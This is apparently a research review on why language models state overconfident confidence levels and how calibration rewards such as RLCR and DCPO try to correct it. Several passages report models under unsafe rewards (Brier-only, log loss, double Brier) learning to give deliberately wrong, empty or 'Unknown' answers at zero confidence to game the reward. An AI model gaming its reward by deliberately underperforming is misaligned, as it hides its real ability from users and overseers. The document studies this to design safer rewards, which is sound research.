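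Percentages in the training text are an even worse guide to how sure the writer is. Zhou and colleagues took 100 uses of "100%" from question and answer posts, after discarding computer code such as "width:100%". Writers negated the phrase in 44 of them, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and expressed complete certainty in only three. Across the Pile, 50%, 95% and 100% are far more common than other percentages. Product descriptions ("100% organic") and statistics ("95% confidence interval") probably account for some of this. A model that has absorbed these frequencies will start with a bias towards a few round numbers, whatever the question.

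Expressions of confidence also vary with the kind of text. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, counted numbers and phrases that express confidence in several types of writing. The number 100 was especially common in newspaper articles, often in quotations from people who said they were absolutely certain. The number 50 was much more frequent in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. The mix of phrases also varied by type. So human writing has no single level of confidence for a model to inherit, and the level a model picks up would depend on the mixture of texts and on which of them a user's question resembles.

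Models can also pick up human phrasing through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Ulmer and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each of four instruction datasets and sorted the phrases into certain, doubtful and ambiguous. Phrases of certainty outnumbered phrases of doubt in every dataset except Tülu 3. The margin is hard to interpret because most phrases in three of the four datasets were ambiguous. Still, if answers on question-and-answer sites lean toward doubt and instruction data leans toward certainty, some of the assertive style of chat models may come from the examples developers chose for fine-tuning.

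### Confidence that follows the language and the listener

Counts of phrases in a corpus show only what a model could have copied. Ulmer and colleagues also checked whether phrases common in human text are common in the output of six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For phrases, τ was between 0.33 and 0.53. Ignoring ties, this means that the more common of two phrases in the human text was also more common in the models' answers 67% to 76% of the time. For numbers the correlation was weaker, between 0.06 and 0.47. Ulmer and colleagues did not know whether the models had trained on these texts. The result is also not very surprising, since "probably" is more common than "undoubtedly" in almost any English.

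Comparing languages gives better evidence, because customs of expressing certainty differ while the questions stay the same. Linguists have found that Japanese speakers hedge by default and that German and Mandarin speakers use more phrases of certainty. Rathi and colleagues put 7,494 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models in five languages and told each model to include a phrase expressing its confidence in each answer. Every prompt contained five examples expressing certainty and five expressing doubt. Native speakers then rated GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong.

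In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases were weak. Strong phrases made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. GPT-4o was right on 77% of the questions in Japanese and 76% in Mandarin, so a difference in knowledge cannot explain the difference in tone. The Mandarin answers were also less reliable than they sounded, since 18% of those with strong phrases were wrong, compared with 11% in English.

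The prompts may have contributed to this pattern. Rathi and colleagues had speakers of each language supply the example phrases, so the expressions of doubt in the Mandarin prompt may have been firmer than those in the Japanese one. GPT-4o had also been through post-training, where raters in each country would follow their own customs. Even so, it is hard to see how the pattern could arise without some human source, since a reward that only favoured confidence would push answers in every language in the same direction.

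Models' expressions of confidence also depend on who they are told they are speaking to. Ulmer and colleagues asked the six commercial models 250 trivia questions while assigning them roles such as an employee trying to impress a boss, a suspect under interrogation and a citizen addressing a monarch. In a neutral setting, most of the models expressed confidence in either words or numbers, or not at all. When the role involved a strict hierarchy, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. People also hedge more when they speak to superiors.

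The same model's calibration varied widely between roles on identical questions, with an expected calibration error (ECE) as high as 0.44. Because the models were instructed to play a part, this is weak evidence about where their default tone comes from. It does show that they have learned in some detail how people hedge, and that these habits can override any information the models have about their own accuracy.

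### Tracing stated confidence to training examples

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to find the training text behind individual confidence statements. This required public training data, so they used three instruction-tuned models from the open OLMo family, together with earlier post-training checkpoints and versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose post-training data is public. Each model answered 4,817 questions from five datasets and then gave a probability that its answer was correct.

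For each reply, a search engine retrieved two sets of ten training examples. The first set shared words with the question and answer, so a question about the prisoner who escaped from Alcatraz would tend to retrieve examples about Alcatraz. The second set shared words with the request for a probability and the model's reply to it, so its examples tended to contain words such as "confidence" or "probability", whatever their subject. The search used BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words.

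The next step was to estimate how much each example had influenced the model. Let $g_d$ be the gradient of the loss on a training example $d$, which describes how that loss changes as each of the model's parameters changes. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the loss on the text of the test, made up of the question, the answer, the request and the stated confidence. A small training step on $d$, with step size $\eta$, changes the loss on the test text by approximately

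$$-\eta\, g_d \cdot g_c$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on $d$ makes the test text more probable. Xia and colleagues used the cosine of the angle between the gradients as the influence score,

$$\psi(d) = \frac{g_d \cdot g_c}{\|g_d\|\,\|g_c\|}$$

which removes the effect of their size. They then compared each of the ten content examples with each of the ten confidence examples, which gives 100 comparisons per question, and calculated a content-to-confidence ratio:

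$$\text{ccr} = \frac{\text{comparisons in which the content example has the higher score}}{\text{comparisons in which the confidence example has the higher score}}$$

A ratio above 1 means that text about the subject tended to have more influence than generic talk about confidence. A ratio below 1 means the opposite, which we would expect if the model were imitating. The table converts each ratio into a percentage, which is the share of comparisons in which text about the subject had more influence.

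| Model | Pretraining data | Post-training data |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 (43%) | 0.80 (44%) |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 (53%) | 1.72 (63%) |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 (53%) | 1.22 (55%) |

Xia and colleagues conclude that OLMo2-13B may be mimicking expressions of certainty without basing them on the subject of the question. The percentages make this finding look less dramatic, because both kinds of text mattered in all three models. On pretraining data, the content examples came out ahead in 43% of the comparisons for OLMo2-13B, the largest model, and 53% for the other two. Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns, but one 13-billion-parameter model is too little evidence for that.

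The method also has problems that its inventors mostly acknowledge. The search misses relevant training text that uses different words, and it examines only ten examples of each kind from a huge corpus. Influence scores for single examples are noisy, so Xia and colleagues report only totals. Even these totals conflict for OLMo2-13B, where confidence examples won most comparisons but the ten content examples usually had a higher average score.

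It is also unclear what the score measures. Xia and colleagues repeated the calculation after deleting the stated confidence from the test text, and the ratios hardly changed. On pretraining data, for example, OLMo2-13B went from 0.75 to 0.74. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but the score may mostly reflect the question, the answer and the wording of the request. The ratio also does not show the direction of the error, since generic text about confidence could teach a model to write 30% as easily as 99%.

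Xia and colleagues also calculated the ratio after each stage of post-training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raised it for some models and not for others, but the ratio generally stayed on the same side of 1. Xia and colleagues suggest that pretraining may decide which kind of text dominates. The evidence is indirect, because the comparison begins after SFT and uses only examples from the post-training data.

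Research on models' internals complicates the idea that overconfidence is purely an imitation of human writing. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that the components that inflate a model's stated confidence are much the same across datasets, and that they respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is right. This pattern is consistent with a learned manner of speaking. However, the paper covers only instruction-tuned models and names post-training as a possible contributor.

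*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that in Gemma, Google's open model, activity at the position just after the answer predicted the stated confidence better than token probabilities alone. Disrupting that activity also disrupted the confidence report. The stated confidence therefore seems to depend partly on an evaluation of the particular answer. The habit could still be inherited from human writing if the model estimates how good its answer is and then reports the estimate on a scale learned from people, on which nearly everything gets at least 80%.

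### Swapping the fine-tuning data

A stronger way to find the source of a habit is to change the training and see whether the habit changes. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* for cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets. Tulu-2, which consists of conversations, is normally used with OLMo, and Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks, is normally used with T5. They repeated every run with three random seeds, producing 12 models.

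Itzhak and colleagues tested each model for 32 biases by comparing its responses to two versions of a question. To test for anchoring, they asked what share of a budget to allocate, and in the second version they first asked whether the share should be more than 74%. The score is positive if the irrelevant number raises the answer. Each model received 32 scores between −1 and 1, and they measured how far apart the models' lists of scores were.

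Models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have similar biases if the biases come from the instruction data, while models built on the same base should have similar biases if they come from pretraining. The average distance was 1.18 between models with the same base and 1.33 between models with different bases. Instruction data made less difference, with an average distance of 1.24 between models that shared it and 1.28 between models that didn't. An algorithm that was given no information about the models' training sorted them into two groups, which matched the base models almost perfectly. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fine-tuned on common datasets.

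The base model clearly had more effect than the choice of instruction data, but the groups overlapped a good deal. Models with the same base were only about 11% closer to each other than to the rest. Random variation was also large for some biases. A preference for keeping things as they are scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 in three runs of OLMo on Tulu-2 that differed only in their seed. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and network design as well as in training text. The experiment therefore shows that something fixed before fine-tuning shapes the biases, but human writing is only one possible cause.

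Itzhak and colleagues do not show that the base models were already biased. They report scores before and after the developers' original fine-tuning for three measures of the preference for sure outcomes and the influence of prior beliefs on logical reasoning. Both models scored between −0.03 and 0.09 before fine-tuning and between −0.32 and 0.53 afterwards. They explain this by supposing that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency, which fine-tuning then brings out. If overconfidence worked the same way, pretraining would determine what kind of overconfidence a model could develop, but it would appear only after post-training.

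Overconfidence, however, is not among the 32 biases. Thirty of them come from Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, who started from a chart of 188 biases and ranked them by how often management publications mention them. Their 35 candidates did not include overconfidence. Itzhak and colleagues added the other two from their own earlier work. One of these, the "certainty effect", is a preference for a sure gain over a risky one that is worth more on average, and is unrelated to how sure a model sounds.

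The biases on the list closest to overconfidence are optimism bias, the planning fallacy (underestimating how long work will take) and the illusion of control. None of the tests for them compares a model's confidence with whether its answer is right. The results also show little sign of a strong inherited tendency. In all four combinations of base model and dataset, the average score for optimism bias was 0.01 or 0.02, and for the planning fallacy it was at most 0.04. Scores for the illusion of control varied more, from −0.01 to 0.23. Itzhak and colleagues suggest applying their method to calibration, so they apparently consider that question open.

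The experiment also did not test reinforcement learning. Itzhak and colleagues replaced one SFT dataset with another, and neither was built to reduce any of the biases. For the main experiment they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. A bias that survives ordinary instruction data may still disappear under a reward that penalises it directly.

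### From the origin of a habit to its removal

There is good evidence that models learn how to express confidence from people. The differences between languages are difficult to explain otherwise, and the original GPT-3 reacted to phrases of certainty without any post-training. The evidence that human writing makes models too confident is much weaker. Explicit phrases in Stack Exchange answers express doubt more often than certainty, the tracing study does not measure overconfidence, and the cross-tuning experiment did not include it. The best argument that human writing causes overconfidence is still that people usually choose to write about what they know, while a model that copies their tone has to answer questions on any subject.

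Knowing where the habit came from would not show whether later training can remove it. Post-training easily removes some inherited habits. It stops Llama 3.1 from running on into scraps of web pages, and RLHF made GPT-4 less likely to repeat popular misconceptions. But habits that post-training creates may be hard to undo with more post-training.

How often the model already does something better matters more for reinforcement learning. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before training them to report confidence. Each model wrote a few high values almost all the time, on wrong answers as well as right ones, and gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its replies. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the replies it produces. If it almost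 never writes 0.6, training can almost never reinforce that value, even when it would have earned a higher reward.

Wang and colleagues make this precise. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model writes the confidence value $c_i$, let $u_i$ be the expected reward for writing it, and let $J$ be the average reward over all the values the model might write. The model calculates $\pi_i$ from a raw score $\eta_i$, and training changes that score in proportion to

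$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose an answer is right 60% of the time, the reward is the negative of the Brier score, and the model chooses between stating a confidence of 0.95 and 0.6. The expected rewards are −0.3625 and −0.24, so 0.6 is better. The expected policy gradient on the logit for 0.6 is p(1 − p) times the difference between these rewards, where p is the model's current probability of writing 0.6. This gradient is about 0.031 when p is 50% and about 0.0012, or 25 times smaller, when p is 1%. It depends on the model's current probabilities, not on whether they came from internet text, instruction data or an earlier round of reinforcement learning.

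The same difficulty appeared when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that included the Brier score. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise, because the model mostly shifted between a few commonly used confidence values. On one set of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues then added a stage of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 replies to each training question, gave each reply a confidence target based on whether it was right and how often the model solved that question, and used equal numbers of examples for every target value. This taught the model to write low and medium confidence values as well as high ones. They tested five reinforcement learning methods with and without this stage, keeping the rewards the same. With all five, the models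 trained with this stage had lower calibration error and similar accuracy, and their confidence values better separated right answers from wrong ones.

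## The view that the right reward removes it

The third view is that developers can remove overconfidence by making the reward depend on the confidence a model states as well as on its answer. Under ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), stated confidence has no effect on the reward, so the reward does not penalize inflated percentages. Changing the reward could work whether pretraining or post-training caused the overconfidence.

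The main example is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani, Puri and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model reasons, gives an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it, and finishes with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \bigl(q - \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\bigr)^2$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]$ is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. The first term is the RLVR reward, and the second subtracts the Brier score for that one answer. The method needs an answer key, so RLHF would need a different correction.

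### How the reward works

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model claims a confidence of 0.9, it earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 when the answer is right and −0.81 when it is wrong, for an average of

$$0.3 \times 0.99 - 0.7 \times 0.81 = -0.27$$

If it claims 0.3 instead, it earns 0.51 when right and −0.09 when wrong, and the average is 0.09. In general, an answer that is right with probability $p$ earns an average of

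$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The subtracted part is zero only when $q = p$, so for a given answer, reporting the true chance of being right gives the highest average reward, $p^2$. With honest reporting, an answer that is more likely to be right also gets a higher average reward. If the model can find an answer with a 50% chance of being right and reports 0.5, its average reward rises from 0.09 to 0.25. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

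The reward puts less weight on correctness when confidence is low. At a stated confidence of $q$, a right answer gets $2q$ more reward than a wrong one. This difference is only 0.2 at a confidence of 0.1, while under RLVR it is always 1. A model that honestly reports low confidence on hard problems therefore gains less reward by solving them.

The reward needs the correctness term. With the Brier penalty alone, an answer given with an honest confidence of 0.3 earns −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

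Log loss, the other common proper scoring rule, causes the same trouble even with the correctness term. An honest 0.3 then earns

$$0.3 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.7\ln 0.7 \approx -0.31$$

which is again less than the 0 for a surely wrong answer at zero confidence. Log loss does reward honesty about whatever answer the model gives. But its penalty for being uncertain is so large that the model does better by choosing an answer it knows is wrong.

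Damani and colleagues showed this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and could either predict the next draw or enter −1, which was always wrong. When the reward used log loss, the model entered −1 with zero confidence almost every time. When the reward used the Brier score, the model kept guessing, got 34.4% right, and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02.

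### Which rewards guarantee honest confidence

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out a general test. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Assuming both functions are smooth, neither false confidence nor a deliberate error can raise the average reward exactly when

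$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} = h(c) \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad f(0) \ge g(0)$$

The condition on $h$ determines whether the reward favors honest confidence. If an answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward changes with the stated confidence $c$ at the rate $(c-p)\,h(c)$. When $h$ is negative, the reward rises until $c$ reaches $p$ and falls afterwards, so only the honest report maximizes it. Under RLVR, $h$ is zero and every report earns the same average reward, so RLVR neither encourages nor discourages honest confidence.

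The condition at zero confidence is meant to keep the model trying to answer correctly. A model that reports its confidence honestly gains from a better answer as long as the reward for being right is at least the reward for being wrong, and the gap between them is smallest at zero confidence. If the reward is correctness minus $k$ times the Brier score, a right answer at zero confidence gets $f(0) = 1-k$ and a wrong one gets $g(0) = 0$, so $k$ can be at most 1. RLCR uses exactly 1, the heaviest calibration penalty that is still safe. Log loss fails the condition at any weight because a right answer at zero confidence would get a reward of minus infinity. Reducing its weight to about 0.19 makes it safe for confidences above roughly 0.5%, and Tan and colleagues saw no deliberate errors with that version.

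They also show how these rewards relate to an exam that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a blank, and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. On such an exam, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above $t$. If the model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds $t$, averaging its score over all values of $t$ produces a safe reward. Weighting each $t$ by $2(1-t)$ produces RLCR.

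To see whether models would exploit unsafe rewards, Tan and colleagues trained three small models, including the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 3B. One dataset was a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from supplied paragraphs. The researchers removed two paragraphs at random, which made some questions much harder. The table compares the theory with Qwen2.5's accuracy on questions of medium difficulty.

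| Reward | Average reward for an honest 0.3 | Chance of being right below which deliberate errors pay more | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | Never | 42.5% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 0.09 | Never | 41.8% |
| Correctness and double Brier | −0.12 | 50% | 23.2% |
| Correctness and log loss | −0.31 | 65% | 6.2% |
| Brier only | −0.21 | 100% | 0.0% |

The models gave up most often on the questions they were least likely to answer correctly. Compared with the correctness reward, the double Brier penalty cut accuracy by 16% on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. Some replies were just "Unknown" with zero confidence.

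The same two unsafe combinations reduced accuracy by only about a percentage point on the original HotpotQA, but to almost zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems. A developer who tried an unsafe reward on easy data could therefore miss the problem. This may be why Damani and colleagues saw no collapse when they used log loss on HotpotQA. They trained on questions with missing paragraphs but reported accuracy on questions with all the necessary paragraphs, where a model gains little by giving up.

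A safe reward guarantees only that the best possible behaviour is honest, and training may not reach it. One reward that passes the test, a hybrid of the Brier score and log loss, cut Qwen2.5's accuracy on the easier problems in the difficult mathematics set from 53% to 33%. The Brier score penalises overstating confidence by 0.1 as much as understating it by 0.1, but other safe rewards penalise one of these small errors more than the other. In most of the experiments, models trained with rewards that penalised overconfidence less ended up more overconfident.

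### What RLCR achieved

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues prepared 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third kept both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third kept one and a third kept neither. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, which had only been pretrained, and trained one copy with RLVR and another with RLCR. They tested the two copies on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six datasets not used in training. All the confidences in the table are percentages the models stated.

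| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: AUROC | Other tests: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLVR changed the model's confidence in the same way on HotpotQA and the other tests, though it seems to have improved calibration on HotpotQA and harmed it elsewhere. Judging from the model's accuracy and ECE, its average confidence was about 93% before training. Afterwards its confidence was almost 100% on nearly everything, so its ECE was its error rate. Accuracy rose by 23 points on HotpotQA, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but it barely changed on the other tests, so the higher confidence widened the gap there. The AUROC of 0.50 shows that the model's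 confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Before any reward training, the base model was right 40% of the time but stated about 93% confidence. RLCR removed nearly all of that gap on HotpotQA, so reinforcement learning can correct overconfidence that it did not create.

The model used a wide range of confidence values and its AUROC rose to 0.69, so it had learned more than its average accuracy. But always reporting that average, 62% on HotpotQA, would have achieved most of the improvement in Brier score. It would give a score of about 0.24, compared with 0.37 for RLVR and 0.21 for RLCR.

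Damani and colleagues also trained a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to judge the RLVR model's answers. On HotpotQA it did nearly as well as RLCR, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, so the RLVR model's text evidently still contained signs of a doubtful answer. On the six other tests the classifier was further behind RLCR, with an ECE of 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.58.

Besides changing the reward, RLCR prompts the model to discuss its uncertainty, but the reward accounts for most of the benefit. Telling the RLCR model to skip this discussion raised its ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.09, and asking the RLVR model to include one lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

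In one example, three models were asked who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud, but all three named someone else. The base model gave a confidence of 0.95 and the RLVR model gave 100%. The RLCR model gave 0.25, after writing that the name it had chosen was not well known in oceanography. RLCR did not stop the model from inventing an answer, and a user who saw only the name would have been no better off.

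### Results on other tests and models

The average ECE of 0.21 on the six other tests reflects both overconfidence and underconfidence. The table lists those tests in order of the RLCR model's accuracy.

| Test | RLCR accuracy | RLVR ECE | RLCR ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
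| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 |

On CommonsenseQA the RLCR model must have been underconfident, because its confidence was off by 30 points and could not have been that far above an accuracy of 91%. If it was mostly underconfident there and mostly overconfident on SimpleQA, its average confidence would have been about 61% on CommonsenseQA and about 46% on SimpleQA, where it was right only 12% of the time. Its confidence would have dropped by about 15 points between the two tests, while its accuracy dropped by 79. It was best calibrated on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was close to its accuracy on HotpotQA. These figures don't show whether the model learned to assess its own knowledge or mainly learned to state lower confidence.

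The model's confidences were also inconsistent on unfamiliar questions. Damani and colleagues sampled several replies to questions with only one right answer, so the confidences of the different answers to each question should have added up to at most 1. The totals nearly met this limit on HotpotQA but were often higher on other datasets, though less so than for RLVR.

*Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an MIT EECS news article about the work, highlights a reduction in calibration error of up to 90%. That figure matches the HotpotQA result. On the six other tests, calibration error was about half what it was before training.

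Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two more models. The result was similar for the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B, which had an ECE of 0.38 after RLVR and 0.09 after RLCR. Qwen3-8B improved much less. Its ECE fell from 0.34 before training to 0.23 after RLCR, and its AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.58. This may be because Qwen3-8B almost never writes a low confidence, as Wang and colleagues found.

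They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics problems. On mathematics tests its ECE was 0.39 before training, 0.26 after RLVR and 0.10 after RLCR, and the two trained versions were equally accurate. Adding a short round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before RLCR, using 500 discussions of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, lowered ECE to 0.08 but reduced accuracy on unrelated tests from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model with SFT often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then entered an apparently random number as its final answer. A sentence in the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

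### Whether calibration costs accuracy

RLCR lost less than a point of accuracy on HotpotQA, but other researchers have measured larger losses. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics with RLVR and with RLCR. Qwen3-8B was 0.6 points less accurate with RLCR, and its ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.16. Qwen2.5-7B was 2.0 points less accurate, and its ECE fell from 0.40 to 0.22. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's output was 7.4 points less accurate, and its ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.29. On six tests outside mathematics, however, RLCR was more accurate than RLVR for two of the three models.

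In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that some loss is unavoidable when a single reward covers both goals. They found that during RLVR training, Qwen3-8B's average confidence on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence score rose from 0.312 to 0.362. These figures appear to be based on token probabilities, because the same two overconfidence scores appear in the paper's results for that measure. For stated confidence, the overconfidence score fell from 0.426 to 0.363 as accuracy improved.

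Their explanation is that the two goals pull the model in opposite directions. Let $R$ be 1 for a right reply and 0 for a wrong one, let $\phi$ be the confidence attached to the reply, and let $\ell$ be the calibration loss, which depends on the average confidence $c$. The directions of change that most improve accuracy and calibration have the inner product

$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}}, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(R,\phi)$$

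If the model is overconfident, more confidence increases the loss, so $\partial\ell/\partial c$ is positive. If right replies also tend to have higher confidence, the covariance is positive. The product is then negative, so a small step towards one goal moves the model away from the other. Making right replies more likely raises average confidence, because they tend to be the more confident ones. Making confident replies less likely improves calibration but removes more right replies than wrong ones.

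This derivation treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed. But when an overconfident model becomes more accurate, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrinks. If the loss is the squared gap between average confidence $c$ and accuracy $r$, including this effect changes the result to

$$2(c-r)\bigl[\text{Var}(R) - \text{Cov}(R,\phi)\bigr]$$

This cannot be negative for an overconfident model, because $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1 and its covariance with $R$ therefore cannot exceed the variance of $R$. So whether the two goals conflict depends on how the training method calculates its updates.

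Ma and colleagues' solution, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), applies a correctness reward only to the tokens of the reasoning and the answer, and a calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. The target confidence is a weighted average of the reply's own correctness and the share of the model's eight replies to the same question that were right. The share makes training steadier because it is less noisy than a single outcome.

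They compared the methods on five sets of mathematics problems. All the versions in the table state their confidence.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy | Average ECE | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% | 0.435 | 82.8% | 25.8% |
| RLVR | 57.4% | 0.372 | 88.0% | 40.0% |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 90.2% | 32.8% |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 90.2% | 41.6% |

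Ma and colleagues emphasise the fall in ECE from 0.435 to 0.128, but RLCR achieved almost all of it. DCPO's main advantage is its accuracy, which is 4.3 points higher than RLCR's and matches the 60.4% that the RLVR model reached when it didn't have to state its confidence. The RLVR model's accuracy was 3 points lower when it did have to. Much of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy may therefore come from the reply format, which DCPO's training handles better.

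RLCR lost accuracy only on the hardest problems. Compared with the RLVR model that stated its confidence, it was more accurate on MATH-500 and on two sets from an easier competition, but 7 points less accurate on AIME 2024 and 4 points less accurate on AIME 2025. This is consistent with RLCR's small bonus for a right answer given at low confidence, though each AIME set has only 30 problems.

Separating the rewards seems to help. When Ma and colleagues recombined DCPO's two rewards, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258. Damani and colleagues had less success with a similar approach, in which they took a model that had finished RLVR and trained only its discussion of uncertainty and its confidence. The model kept its accuracy, but its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. DCPO may do better because it trains both the answer and the confidence from the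 start, before RLVR has made the model's confidence nearly uniform.

DCPO does not guarantee honest confidence. Its calibration reward is the negative of the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target, which Tan and colleagues point out is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model solves a question 60% of the time, cannot tell its right replies from its wrong ones, and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 0.8 for right replies and 0.3 for wrong ones. Because most targets are 0.8, the model does best by always claiming 0.8. Squaring the difference would make 0.6 the best claim. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to honest confidence, but their proof assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so the theory does not fully explain the low ECE that DCPO achieves in experiments.

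Lee and Lee try to protect accuracy by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. Their method, RL-ARC, penalises any gap between the two when the answer is right, and penalises confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. On mathematics, accuracy was 0.3 to 2.8 points below RLVR's, a smaller loss than with RLCR for every model, and ECE was slightly lower than RLCR's. But the added penalties also mean that the model can earn more by misstating its confidence. If both have a weight of 0.5, an answer with an even chance of being right earns the most when the model states a confidence of about 0.44. This slight bias towards underconfidence may help on unfamiliar tests, where most models are still overconfident.

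### What sampling can reach

Wang and colleagues found that training can reinforce only the statements of confidence a model already writes. The same limit applies to answer probabilities. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) use this limit to explain why RLVR fails to improve calibration. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that states the model's choice, such as "A" or "Safe", after the model has written its reasoning.

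They drew 64 replies to each question from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using questions from CommonsenseQA and a content moderation dataset. Depending on the model and dataset, the model gave its chosen token a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of replies, whether the choice was right or wrong. Almost no replies expressed doubt in this way, so RLVR had almost none to reinforce. Even if there had been more, a reward for correctness alone would not have favoured them for expressing doubt.

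Another experiment suggests why these probabilities are so high. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question that had led to the opposite choice. The model switched its choice in 92% to 100% of cases, again with near certainty. The reasoning determines the choice before the model states it, so the probability mostly reflects how clearly the text favors one option and is a poor measure of whether the reasoning is sound.

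Yaldiz and colleagues call the untrained models base models, but the released Qwen3 models with these names have already been through post-training, so the experiment doesn't show that pretraining leaves reinforcement learning nothing it can use. The experiment also doesn't apply directly to RLCR, which rewards a number the model writes, because a model can write 0.6 with a token probability of 0.99. Damani and colleagues' results with Qwen2.5-7B show that training can sometimes overcome the limit for stated confidence.

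Yaldiz and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the probability of the choice directly. Reinforcement learning continues to train the reasoning, while a prediction loss like the one in SFT trains the token that states the choice. This loss pushes the probability of the choice towards 1 if it was right, and pushes the probabilities of all the options towards equality if it was wrong. The model can therefore learn to be less certain without first producing an uncertain reply by chance.

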